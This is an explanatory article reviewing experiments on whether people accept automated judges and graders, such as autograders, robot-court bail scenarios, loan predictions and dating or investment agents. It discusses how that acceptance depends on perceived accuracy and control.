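# Human acceptance of automated judges and graders, and how it depends on perceived accuracy

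## What does it mean to accept an automated judge?

An automated judge is a computer system that delivers a verdict on a case, such as a bail decision or an arbitration award. An automated grader scores a piece of work or an answer against a standard. Courts and public agencies already rely on algorithms for some decisions, universities mark homework and exams with software, and AI developers use language models to score the answers of other language models. Psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied whether people accept such verdicts and under what conditions, mostly through experiments.

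In an introductory programming course with about 600 students, homework and exams included questions that showed a few lines of code and asked for a plain-English description of what the code does. Software marked the descriptions, and the marks counted towards the final grade. A student who correctly writes that the code "returns whether x is odd or even" may well be marked wrong. *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and explains that the grader weighs single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so a sentence with both "odd" and "even" gives it conflicting evidence. The student then sees some model answers on the screen and a button to appeal to a human.

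The student's answer was a false negative, a correct answer that the grader marked wrong. A false positive is a wrong answer that earns credit. In this course the software marked 10% of correct answers wrong and 15% of wrong answers correct. The instructor had tuned it to favour false positives over false negatives, believing that false negatives did more harm.

### Accuracy, perceived accuracy and acceptance

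Three different quantities are in play when the student looks at that mark, and discussions of "trust in AI" often run them together.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the verdict matches a reference label, the answer that the people checking the grader treat as correct. Doubts about those labels therefore make the accuracy figure doubtful too. *Strategies for Deploying Unreliable AI Graders in High-Transparency High-Stakes Exams* (Azad, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier exam in the same kind of course, for which two researchers scored all 1,140 submitted answers without seeing the software's marks and settled their disagreements in discussion with a third. The software agreed with the resulting labels 89% of the time. The two researchers had not agreed perfectly with each other either. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1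 when agreement is complete, was 0.83, compared with 0.74 between the software and the final labels.

Perceived accuracy is the accuracy that a person believes or expects a judge to have. It can differ greatly from real accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and offered them a statistical model for the same task. Participants who had seen neither the model's performance nor their own expected the model to get 61% of the 50 ranks exactly right and expected to get 33% right themselves. The real figures were 12% and 4%. Experiencing an error does not necessarily make perceptions more accurate. Azad and colleagues found no correlation between how reliable students thought the grader was and whether it had mis-marked their own exam answers.

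A person can also believe that two graders are equally accurate overall but expect different errors from each, so a single percentage doesn't fully capture what they believe. The difference matters to a student about to sit an exam, who will mind one kind of error much more than the other. Hsu and colleagues asked students for four separate estimates, including the chance that a correct answer is marked wrong and the chance that a wrong one is marked right. Many students had never considered the second kind of error.

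Accepting an automated judge means being willing to choose it, to abide by its verdict or to call its procedure fair. Studies differ in which of these they measure, so readers need to know the measure to interpret a finding about "acceptance".

### The hypothesis and the term d

The central hypothesis is that acceptance depends only on perceived accuracy. If so, people accept two judges equally whenever they believe the two to be equally accurate, whether human or machine. The alternative is that a machine gains or loses something merely by being a machine. Both possibilities fit in one line:

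acceptance = g(perceived accuracy) + d

Here g is a function that increases with perceived accuracy and is the same for every judge. The term d applies only to machine judges.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people rate a human judge 4 on a seven-point scale if they believe the judge is 80% accurate and 5 if they believe the judge is 90% accurate, with a straight line in between. If d = 0, a machine they believe is 90% accurate also gets a 5, and the hypothesis holds. If d = −0.5, the same machine gets a 4.5, as would a human they believe is 85% accurate, so a machine has to seem five percentage points more accurate than a human to get the same rating. If d = +0.5, people would prefer a machine to a human they thought was less than five points more accurate.

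The acceptance gap is the difference in acceptance between a human judge and an automated judge in otherwise identical conditions. In the terms of the equation:

acceptance gap = g(perceived accuracy of the human) − g(perceived accuracy of the machine) − d

So a gap alone can't be used to infer d, because it may come entirely from a belief that the human gets more cases right. To find d, a researcher has to hold perceived accuracy equal, or measure it and subtract its effect. The remaining gap is the gap left after accounting for perceived accuracy and any other measured beliefs, and it is an estimate of −d.

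That makes d a residual, so it includes anything the researcher failed to measure. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list five mechanisms that can turn people against algorithms. Two of them plausibly lower perceived accuracy and so work through g: a belief that certain human experts have knowledge no algorithm has, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. Two others, a desire to stay in control and a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by algorithms, are unrelated to accuracy and belong in d. The fifth, a harsher reaction to a machine's error than to a person's, could work through either. A negative d may therefore reflect prejudice, or a considered view that decisions about a person's liberty or livelihood should be made by somebody who can answer for them.

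Taken at face value, the early results from the airline experiment and its companion studies suggest that d is below 0. Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose whether a model's forecasts or a human's would determine a cash bonus, and rate their confidence in each on a five-point scale. Most of those who reported equal confidence in the two chose the human. Most people picked the model only if they were more confident in it.

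There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. In four of the five studies "the human" was the participant, so the result mixes reluctance to use a machine with attachment to one's own judgment. A five-point scale is also coarse, so someone who rates both forecasters 3 may still think one is slightly better. Finally, a forced choice between two options that seem equally good shows which one a person prefers but little about how strongly. If everyone had even a slight bias against the machine, they would all choose the human.

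### How researchers measure acceptance

The cheapest method is a written scenario. Participants read about a decision, learn whether a human or a machine made it, and rate how fair or acceptable they find it. The robot-court experiments, which compare human and machine judges in legal cases, work this way. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2023), in *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, ran three such experiments with 1,192 UK residents, using scenarios about stock-market investment and online dating. They varied the decision-maker, the promised benefits and the participant's control over the decision, but described the human's and the machine's expertise in the same way. Under those conditions they found little evidence of a default aversion to algorithms. They also point out that earlier studies often gave the human relevant expertise or experience and described the machine simply as a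 computer able to make calculations. Any gap in ratings may then reflect the difference in described competence, which belongs in g and not in d.

Other researchers ask participants to choose between judges. Participants then have to compare the judges, which they wouldn't have to do if they read about only one, and even a mild preference becomes an all-or-nothing answer.

A choice between a human and a model means something different when money depends on it. In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion*, participants forecast how well business-school applicants would do, and earned a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the actual result. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts $1.38, so participants who chose their own forecasts gave up about 40 cents in expectation. A bonus of this kind rewards only accuracy, so someone may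 consider a machine an unfair judge of applicants and still bet on it. A bet can therefore show more acceptance than a fairness rating from the same person.

The last common measure is whether people override the machine or ask somebody else to. On the exam that Azad and colleagues studied, the software denied credit to 203 students, of whom 69 appealed. Only 4 of the 69 had answered correctly, against 3 of the 134 who let the mark stand, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Students had already had up to three attempts at the question, which left few correct answers wrongly marked. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of distrust, because an appeal takes one click and might win a mark, so students also appeal out of hope. Teachers, unlike students, can keep the final say. The 19 school teachers in Tian, Liu and colleagues' *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading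 of Student Work* (2025) valued the rapid written feedback from an AI platform but distrusted its scores and wanted humans to oversee them. The power to override may itself raise acceptance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output, even slightly.

Measures of acceptance disagree, sometimes within one questionnaire. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports a survey of students who had an automated grader for their proofs, on a scale from −2 to 2. General trust in AI graders was below neutral in all three groups of students, between −0.51 and −0.22. On two questions about possible uses of such graders, the same groups averaged between 0.63 and 0.98. When asked to choose between instant feedback from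 an AI grader and more reliable feedback from a human, they averaged close to zero. Depending on which answers are quoted, the survey could be used as evidence that students reject automated graders, welcome them or have no strong view.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The literature is dominated by two terms, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term in 2015 for people who bet on a human forecaster over a better statistical model, especially after seeing the model err. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore named it in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), after six experiments in which ordinary participants mostly gave more weight to advice labeled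 as algorithmic.

Their main measure is weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

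Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice under two different labels. The advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates, so the team could truthfully describe it either as other people's judgment or as the output of a very simple algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 people judged how heavy a man was from a photograph. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. The last result is perhaps the most striking, since romance seems to call for human insight. When the team asked 119 researchers to predict it, they expected, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

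These results do not establish that d is above 0, because the experiments held the real quality of the advice constant but let perceived accuracy vary with the label, as it probably did. In a further experiment that reused the airline task, participants rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.76 out of 5 and in the human estimate at 2.69. With a bonus at stake, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm barely differed between those two conditions, but people were more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53). Fewer people chose the algorithm when its lead in perceived accuracy was smaller, which is roughly what one would expect if d were zero, though a preference for one's own opinion would produce the same drop.

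The 2015 and 2019 papers also conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues note that other authors cite the aversion paper as proof that people generally distrust algorithms, even though its participants tended to prefer the model or have no preference before they had seen any forecasts. Logg and colleagues' own participants fell well short of deferring to the algorithm. When told that it had combined the estimates of 314 people, they gave its advice a weight of only 0.34, though the researchers think a weight close to 1 would have served them best.

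### Why rejecting a machine need not be bias

Someone who prefers a human judge because they believe the human decides 85% of cases correctly and the machine only 70% holds both to the same standard. They would just as readily reject a human they believed was right 70% of the time. In the equation, d is zero and g accounts for the whole preference.

Sunstein and Gaffe observe that writers apply the phrase "algorithm aversion" to people who prefer humans, whether algorithms actually perform better, nobody knows which performs better, or humans perform better. Preferring the human looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is better, may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows, and does not seem to be a mistake when humans are better.

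People who give little weight to a machine's advice may also discount advice from other people. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals who make forecasts as part of their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to an algorithm's advice, which hurt their accuracy, but they also heavily discounted human advice. If the experiment had tested only the algorithm's advice, they would have seemed hostile to algorithms.

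Someone with d at zero may reject a machine that is better than the human judge because they wrongly believe it is less accurate. This is algorithm aversion in the full sense, because they choose the worse judge. A credible record of the machine's performance should correct this factual error. If d is below zero, the same record helps only if the machine's lead over the human is large enough to offset the penalty.

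## Are human and machine judges rated alike when both are called accurate?

One way to estimate d is to tell people that a human judge and a machine are both highly accurate, then measure any remaining gap in acceptance. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two such experiments with large samples of Americans. In both, participants rated the machine's procedure as less fair. However, their answers suggest that they believed the description more readily of the human, so part of that gap may not belong in d.

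### The robot-court experiments

Each participant read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with what he says is a smudged lens, and the dispute goes to arbitration. In the second, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asks for bail. In the third, he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery, and he faces five to fifteen years in prison. Every decision goes against John, who is denied the refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence.

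Chen and colleagues also randomly varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the judge reached the decision. Hearings and understandable decisions raised the ratings of both kinds of judge. The researchers described both kinds as highly competent. In the bail story, the human judges are "very experienced", the algorithm uses advanced statistical and machine-learning techniques, and both can predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend "to a very high degree of accuracy".

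Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the judge's procedure was fair, which is the study's measure of acceptance. On later pages, they rated whether the judge had considered all the relevant facts and whether the judge had understood John's perspective. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how often the judge decides correctly, and said whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments.

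Chen and colleagues recruited 1,710 people for Study 1 in September 2020, through a service that matches its samples to the US population by age, gender, race and politics. Participants rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human on average, with a standard error of 0.097. The published regression implies gaps of about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. The differences among these three gaps are well within chance, and the researchers report no evidence that the gap grows with the stakes. But the test was weak, because the margin of error is wide enough that the true gap for sentencing could exceed the one for refunds by more than half a point.

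The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. Participants rated the human arbitrator in the refund dispute about 3.6 and the algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, whether a human or an algorithm conducts it.

Study 2, in March 2021, used only the bail story and recruited 5,086 people. The gap was 0.578 points (standard error 0.050). Roughly one participant in five misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so some people evidently read carelessly. Careless reading tends to shrink the gap, because people who don't notice who the judge is will answer alike in both conditions.

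The gap of 0.578 points is moderate. It is about a third of a standard deviation, since the standard error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. On average, participants still rated the algorithm's fairness slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4. The published coefficients imply mean ratings of about 4.2 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the human.

### How mediation analysis divides the gap

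To find out why people rated the algorithm lower, Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into the part that works through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, illustrate this with an old farming problem. Certain soil fumigants increase oat yields and also kill eelworms, which attack the crop. A researcher may want to know how much of the extra yield comes from having fewer eelworms.

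In the robot-court experiments the treatment is the type of judge, the outcome is the fairness rating and one possible mediator is perceived accuracy. Take a single participant. Let M(human) be the accuracy she would estimate after reading about a human judge, and M(machine) her estimate after reading about an algorithm. Let Y(judge, accuracy) be the fairness rating she would give to that type of judge while holding that belief about its accuracy. The total effect of replacing the human with a machine is then

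total effect = Y(machine, M(machine)) − Y(human, M(human))

Adding and subtracting Y(machine, M(human)) splits this into two parts:

mediation effect = Y(machine, M(machine)) − Y(machine, M(human))

direct effect = Y(machine, M(human)) − Y(human, M(human))

For the mediation effect, the judge is always a machine and only the belief about accuracy changes, so the effect is the difference in g. The direct effect is d, because only the judge changes while the belief stays the same.

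Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a participant's fairness rating rises by 0.1 points for each percentage point of perceived accuracy. She thinks the human judge is 85% accurate and gives a fairness rating of 4.5. She thinks the machine is 82% accurate and gives it 3.9. The total effect is −0.6. Her lower estimate of the machine's accuracy reduces its rating by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points, so the mediation effect is −0.3, half of the total. The other −0.3 is the direct effect.

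Nobody can observe Y(machine, M(human)), the rating a participant would give a machine judge if she believed it was exactly as accurate as she would have believed a human judge to be. Researchers have to estimate it from other people's answers. In the simplest model, they calculate how much the type of judge shifts the average accuracy estimate, and how much fairness ratings rise with the accuracy estimate among participants who read about the same type of judge. They then multiply the two numbers to get the average mediation effect. Chen and colleagues used a more flexible version of this model.

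### What carried the gap in Study 2

They ran the analysis four times on the Study 2 data, once for each measured belief. The total effect in these models is −0.594, slightly different from the raw gap of 0.578, presumably because the models also adjust for participants' trust in legal authorities.

| Belief about the judge | Mediation effect (points) | Share of total effect | Direct effect in the same model (points) |
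|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.174 | 29.3% | −0.419 |
| Thoroughness | −0.162 | 27.3% | −0.433 |
| Understanding of John's perspective | −0.071 | 12.0% | −0.523 |
| Voice | −0.012 | 2.0% | −0.582 |

People who thought an algorithm and a human equally accurate still rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair. The direct effect in the accuracy model is −0.419 (95% confidence interval −0.499 to −0.34). At face value, this contradicts the strict hypothesis that acceptance depends only on perceived accuracy, which predicts a direct effect of zero.

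The −0.419 reflects more than a dislike of machines. The accuracy model counts as "direct" every effect that does not pass through the accuracy estimate, including the effects of believing that an algorithm is less thorough, understands John less well and gives him less of a voice. These three beliefs account for 0.162 + 0.071 + 0.012 = 0.245 points, which leaves about 0.17.

The percentages give the same result. The four shares add up to 29.3 + 27.3 + 12.0 + 2.0 = 70.6%, which leaves about 29% of the gap, roughly as much as perceived accuracy accounts for on its own. Chen and colleagues do not add the shares themselves, and the sum is only approximate because the four beliefs probably influence each other. For example, a participant who thinks the judge considered all the facts may therefore think the verdict is more likely to be correct, and it isn't clear whether to attribute that effect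 to thoroughness or to accuracy.

Imai and Yamamoto (2013), in *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms*, point out that the usual approach to several mediators implicitly assumes that they don't affect one another, and they offer alternative assumptions for cases where they do. Chen and colleagues followed Imai and Yamamoto's approach. In each of their four analyses, the other three beliefs can influence the one under study, but not the reverse. Thoroughness can therefore affect accuracy in one analysis and be affected by it in another. If the beliefs are linked, the four analyses cannot all have the order right. Their shares may then not add up to a meaningful total, and the remainder has no confidence interval.

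Chen and colleagues call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors and the other two "soft", or distinctively human. The hard factors account for more than half of the gap and the soft factors for 14%. They infer that algorithms with demonstrably better records could close or even reverse the gap.

A mediation effect is the product of two steps, so the 2% for voice could be small because either step is small. Hearings raised fairness ratings, so people evidently care whether John gets to speak. Replacing the human with an algorithm probably did little to change how much voice they thought he had, because the story stated outright whether he got a hearing.

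### Beliefs that nobody randomised

Participants were randomly assigned a judge to read about, but not a belief about how accurate that judge was. Those who think an algorithm is accurate may differ in many ways from those who think it is inaccurate, and some of these differences may also affect how fair they find it.

Imai and colleagues use an experiment to show how this can go wrong. In it, 136 students watched television news about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One broadcast presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The experiment was meant to test whether the second version made students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about public order. But a student's political ideology could affect both concern for public order and tolerance of the Klan, and randomly assigning students to a broadcast does not remove that link.

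Mediation analysis therefore relies on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that the treatment is as good as random, which an experiment can guarantee. The second is that the mediator is also as good as random among people who received the same treatment and share the same measured background traits. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that even randomisation cannot enforce the second part. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) reports that estimates of direct and indirect effects still typically rest on this assumption.

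Chen and colleagues call the assumption strong and say nobody can verify it empirically. They adjusted for one obvious threat to it, trust in legal authorities, which they measured before participants read the story. Someone who distrusts courts will probably think any judge is both unfair and careless.

Other traits can still make accuracy estimates and fairness ratings rise and fall together, even if neither causes the other. Some people habitually pick high numbers on any scale, and some will feel sorry for John and mark the judge down on everything. Both habits would inflate the 29.3% and make the remaining gap look too small. Imprecise measurement has the opposite effect, because a single guess between 0 and 100 captures a person's belief only roughly, which weakens the measured link between accuracy and fairness. Nobody knows which error is larger. Imai and colleagues recommend calculating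 how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn the result, but the robot-court article reports no such calculation.

The order of the questions adds another doubt. As a mediator, perceived accuracy has to come before the fairness judgment, but participants rated fairness first and estimated accuracy three questions later. They may well have had a view of the judge's accuracy all along, but those who rated the procedure unfair may also have lowered their accuracy estimates to stay consistent. The data would look the same either way. If they lowered their estimates, part of the 29.3% reflects the effect of fairness on perceived accuracy, and perceived accuracy explains less of the gap than the table suggests. The small share for voice is some evidence against a general spillover, since that question came last and a low fairness rating should have lowered it too. The evidence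 isn't strong, because the story left little doubt about whether John had spoken.

### The same predictions under two labels

John's judges were described as accurate, but with no record of their performance. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports a University of Toronto experiment that gave participants a record. In it, 179 US crowdworkers each assessed predictions about the same ten loan applicants, in random order. Some were told that the predictions came from a "credit analyst", others that they came from a "statistical model". A model had in fact produced them all, and the researchers had altered its output so that it wrongly predicted default for four applicants who repaid. Under either label, six of the ten predictions were right.

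For each applicant, participants first guessed on a five-point scale whether the prediction was right, with a bonus for the best guessers. They then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Next, they rated how fair and how understandable the prediction was, and indicated whether they would trust the predictor to decide on real loans. After the tenth applicant, they answered similar questions about the predictor as a whole.

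In these final answers, participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every measure, by 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how well they understood the predictions and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use it. The difference in fairness is about the same size as in the bail experiment.

Mok and colleagues argue that people react to the algorithm itself, not only to a guess that it would perform worse than a human. Their data support only part of this. Participants saw the same six successes and four failures and still thought the model less accurate, so some of the fairness gap may have come from lower perceived accuracy. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so it does not isolate d. It does show that an identical, visible record is not enough to make perceived accuracy identical.

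The design also makes it hard to argue that people doubt a machine's accuracy only because they have already rated it unfair. For each applicant, participants guessed accuracy before rating fairness, and their guesses could earn money. They still guessed lower accuracy for the model, by 0.41 standard deviations. The separation isn't complete, because guesses about later applicants came after fairness ratings of earlier ones.

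The gap became clear only after participants saw a mistake. Before then, the model and the analyst got similar ratings, with differences of 0.03 to 0.13 standard deviations that could easily be chance. After the first mistake, the model was rated lower than the analyst by 0.40 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.34 for fairness and 0.35 for trust. An identical record can therefore lead to different beliefs because the same error lowers ratings of the machine more, which fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasting models.

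In the robot-court experiments, by contrast, participants rated the algorithm lower than the human judge although they never saw it make a mistake. One possible reason for the difference is that John always loses and the story never reveals whether the decision was right, so a reader who sympathises with him may feel that it was wrong. Another is that predicting loan repayments seems a more natural job for a statistical model than deciding whether to keep someone in jail. A third is that the loan study, with 179 participants, was too small to reliably detect a small initial gap.

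Mok and colleagues also varied the gender of the wrongly rejected applicants. For about half of the participants all four were women, and for the rest two were women and two were men. When all four were women, ratings of the model fell further after the first error than ratings of the analyst did, by 0.71 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.43 for fairness. When the errors were evenly split, the differences were not statistically significant, but they also went against the model and were as large as 0.35. Given that overlap and the roughly 45 people in each of the four groups, the contrast between the two conditions is only suggestive.

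The gap between the analyst and the model is wider in the written praise than in the ratings. Of the 44 comments on the analyst that the researchers could classify, 11 contained praise, compared with 2 of the 34 on the model. Two participants praised the fairness of an analyst who had predicted that every single woman would default. But complaints about poor performance were also more common for the analyst (32% of comments) than for the model (24%).

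### What "equally accurate" does and does not equalise

Survey researchers have a general explanation for why people can form different beliefs from the same description. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) call two versions of a story information equivalent if the detail that differs between them does not change readers' beliefs about the background. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, which the story called either "a democracy" or "not a democracy". Readers of the "democracy" version thought the country more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. When the story stated the country's alliances and trade, the differences in belief about those subjects narrowed but almost never disappeared. Beliefs about religion, race and oil reserves, which the story did not mention,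 still differed widely between the two groups.

"Algorithm" and "judge" are labels of the same kind, and the phrase about a very high degree of accuracy plays the same role as the stated alliances. It should narrow the difference in perceived accuracy without closing it. The mediation result fits this. Perceived accuracy can explain part of the gap only if participants rated the algorithm as less accurate than the human, so many of them cannot have taken the shared phrase to mean that the two were equally accurate. How much the phrase narrowed the difference is unknown, because every version of the story included it. The phrase is also vague, since "very high" could mean one figure for a judge and another for software.

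Participants' beliefs about things other than accuracy have even less reason to match. The human judge was described as having experience and the algorithm as having a method, the kind of difference that Schaap and colleagues criticise in earlier studies. Experience on the bench may suggest that a judge has learned to weigh all the facts of a case, and perceived thoroughness accounted for almost as much of the gap as perceived accuracy did. Participants may also have thought that the two judges make different kinds of mistakes at the same overall rate, or that only the human could be held to account for them. They may even have inferred that John's state is short of money or doesn't much care about defendants if it leaves bail to an algorithm. The experiment measured none of these last three beliefs, so any effect they had is part of the remaining 29%.

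Dafoe and colleagues address some of this by making it clear in the story that chance decided the feature under study, which gives readers less reason to infer anything else from it. In one of their experiments, a firm allocates places in its day-care centre by lottery, and employees who win a place are compared with employees who don't. Beliefs about the firm differed less between the two versions than when the story merely mentioned a childcare subsidy, though some differences persisted. A robot-court story could have the court assign each bail application to a judge or an algorithm by lottery, so that readers would have the same state and court in mind in both conditions.

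A lottery wouldn't equalise beliefs about the judge, since many people think machines are by nature less thorough or less understanding. The story would have to address each of those qualities, and Dafoe and colleagues warn that each added detail makes a scenario harder to believe. Readers who already doubt that an algorithm is as accurate as an experienced judge are unlikely to accept that it understands John's perspective as well as the judge does.

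## Does acceptance rise when the machine is more accurate?

In three experiments, people accepted a machine more readily when it was described as more accurate. Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so the result does not depend on the assumptions behind the robot-court mediation analysis. The remaining questions are how large the effect is and how much more accurate than a human a machine must be before people like the two equally.

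### Who should decide on a loan or a traffic fine?

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) asked 3,971 US crowdworkers to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: a $20,000 car loan, a place in a clinical trial, a contested traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. Each participant started with a randomly assigned judge, either a human or an algorithm, and could switch to the other.

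Before choosing, participants learned a few facts about both judges, and the software also varied these facts at random. Algorithms were described as "fairly accurate" or "fairly inaccurate" based on past performance, or the participant knew nothing about their past performance. The same three conditions applied to humans. The algorithm was sometimes cheaper (a loan at 3% instead of 5%, for instance, or a fine of $200 instead of $300) and sometimes faster (two hours instead of five days). The table gives the share of participants who chose the algorithm.

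| | Algorithm fairly inaccurate | Algorithm's accuracy unknown | Algorithm fairly accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fairly inaccurate | 52.0% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Human's accuracy unknown | 33.0% | 50.2% | 63.1% |
| Human fairly accurate | 26.0% | 42.0% | 55.1% |

The share of participants who choose the algorithm rises with each improvement in its accuracy and falls with each improvement in the human's. When the two are described as equally accurate, participants split almost evenly, so they seem indifferent between human and machine.

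The table averages over differences in price and speed that never favored the human. The algorithm was cheaper for about half of the participants and faster for about half. When price and speed were equal, 60% chose the human if both judges were fairly accurate, 64% if both were fairly inaccurate and 65% if their accuracy was unknown. The article also reports that 52.2% of all participants chose the algorithm, but this figure would have been lower if the survey had sometimes made the human cheaper.

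So d appears to be negative here. Bambauer and Risch say they cannot tell from their data whether the 65% reflects assumptions about error rates or a principle that humans should decide. But the figure fell only to 60% when participants learned that both judges were fairly accurate, so assumed error rates seem to explain little of it, unless people take "fairly accurate" to mean something different for software than for a bank clerk.

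Many participants had such a weak preference between the algorithm and the human that their random starting assignment mattered as much as price. *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, a summary two lawyers wrote for the Brookings Institution, reports that 38% chose the algorithm when it matched the human on price and speed, 47% when it was faster, and 57% when it was cheaper. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% ended with it, compared with 42% of those who started with the human.

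When the human was fairly inaccurate and the algorithm fairly accurate, 21% of people still chose the human, even though the human was never cheaper or faster. Inertia accounts for part of this, since 28.5% of those who started with the human chose the human, compared with 13.2% of those who had to switch to get one.

Bambauer and Risch conclude that price matters more to people than accuracy, but the ranking depends on which accuracy comparison is used. A lower price raised the share of people choosing the algorithm by 19 percentage points. Learning that the algorithm was fairly accurate raised it by 12 points compared with knowing nothing about its accuracy, and by 29 points compared with learning that it was fairly inaccurate. The researchers chose the size of the discount and the wording about accuracy, so neither ranking is good evidence of how price and accuracy compare in general.

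The choices were also hypothetical, and people who earn money from online tasks may be unusually comfortable with algorithms. Even so, more than twenty workers wrote to the researchers to ask for a human to overrule the survey software after it rejected them for failing an attention check.

### Do higher stakes favour the human?

Bambauer and Risch report that people were more likely to want a human decision-maker as the stakes rose. The share who chose the algorithm was 58.4% for a loan, 56.4% for a gift card, 50.3% for a clinical trial and 44.0% for a traffic fine.

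This order fits the claim only loosely. The trial offered a promising drug for a disorder that can be life-threatening, which surely matters more than a $250 fine, yet more people chose the algorithm for the trial than for the fine. The $20,000 loan and the gift card drew about the same support. A pilot also included a criminal charge, and the preference for a human was not statistically significantly stronger there than for the traffic offence.

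The traffic case also stands out because the driver, who rolled slowly through a stop sign as most drivers do, hopes the court will let it pass. People may expect more leniency from a human. If so, they prefer a human judge because of the kind of decision being made, and a larger fine would do little to change that preference.

Other evidence is mixed. A 2021 study by Shir Raviv, cited by Bambauer and Risch, found that people preferred humans for high-stakes decisions about COVID-19. The robot-court experiments found no such pattern, though their test of it was weak.

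### How much accuracy is control worth?

People lose some control when a machine decides for them, even if it decides well. In their 2023 experiments, Schaap and colleagues found that acceptance depended on benefits and control. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, then used a conjoint experiment to measure how people weigh one against the other.

The dating study was a conjoint experiment, which presents options as bundles of features and varies each feature independently. It asked 210 people aged 18 to 50 to imagine that a dating service would pick a partner for them, using either a human expert or an algorithm, and that they could choose which. The expert and the algorithm were each described as either 75% or 95% accurate, and as either making a recommendation the user could reject or deciding alone. These features gave 16 possible pairs. Each participant saw one pair,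 summarised in a table, and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

The features vary independently, so the effect of each is the difference between averages. Participants who saw a 95% accurate algorithm gave an average answer of 4.19, and those who saw a 75% accurate one gave 2.89. The 20-point increase in accuracy therefore moved the average answer by 1.30 towards the algorithm. The same increase in the human's accuracy moved it by 1.21 towards the human. Giving the user the final say moved it by 1.70 if the algorithm offered it and 1.69 if the human did.

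All four effects are on the same seven-point scale, so one can convert accuracy into control. The simplest model is

preference = 4 + d + a × (machine's accuracy − human's accuracy) + c × (machine's control − human's control)

where 4 is the midpoint of the scale, accuracy is in percentage points and control is 1 if the user has the final say and 0 if not. The averages above give a ≈ 0.063 and c ≈ 1.7. The rate of exchange is c/a, or about 27 percentage points of accuracy for the final say. Schaap and Bosse do not calculate this rate, and it goes beyond the 20-point range that they tested. What the data show directly is that participants valued the final say more than an improvement from 75% to 95%. At the calculated rate, an agent that is right 75% of the time and then takes away the user's veto could not make up for it even by becoming perfect.

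The trade-off between control and performance was very different in a stock-market version with 211 participants, where the agents offered an expected return of 3% or 21%. The higher return raised preferences by more than two points, while having the final say raised them by 0.50 if the algorithm offered it and 0.67 if the human did. By the same calculation, control was worth only about four to six percentage points of return.

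A third study gave 210 people a real £1 to invest. The higher return again moved preferences by about two points, but control had no detectable effect. The researchers infer that people care little about control when real stakes are involved. But the stakes were small, and the only control was a button to cancel the investment and keep the £1. People who expect to make 21 pence have little reason to value that button, but they might value a veto much more if their bail or degree depended on the decision.

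### Where is the point of indifference?

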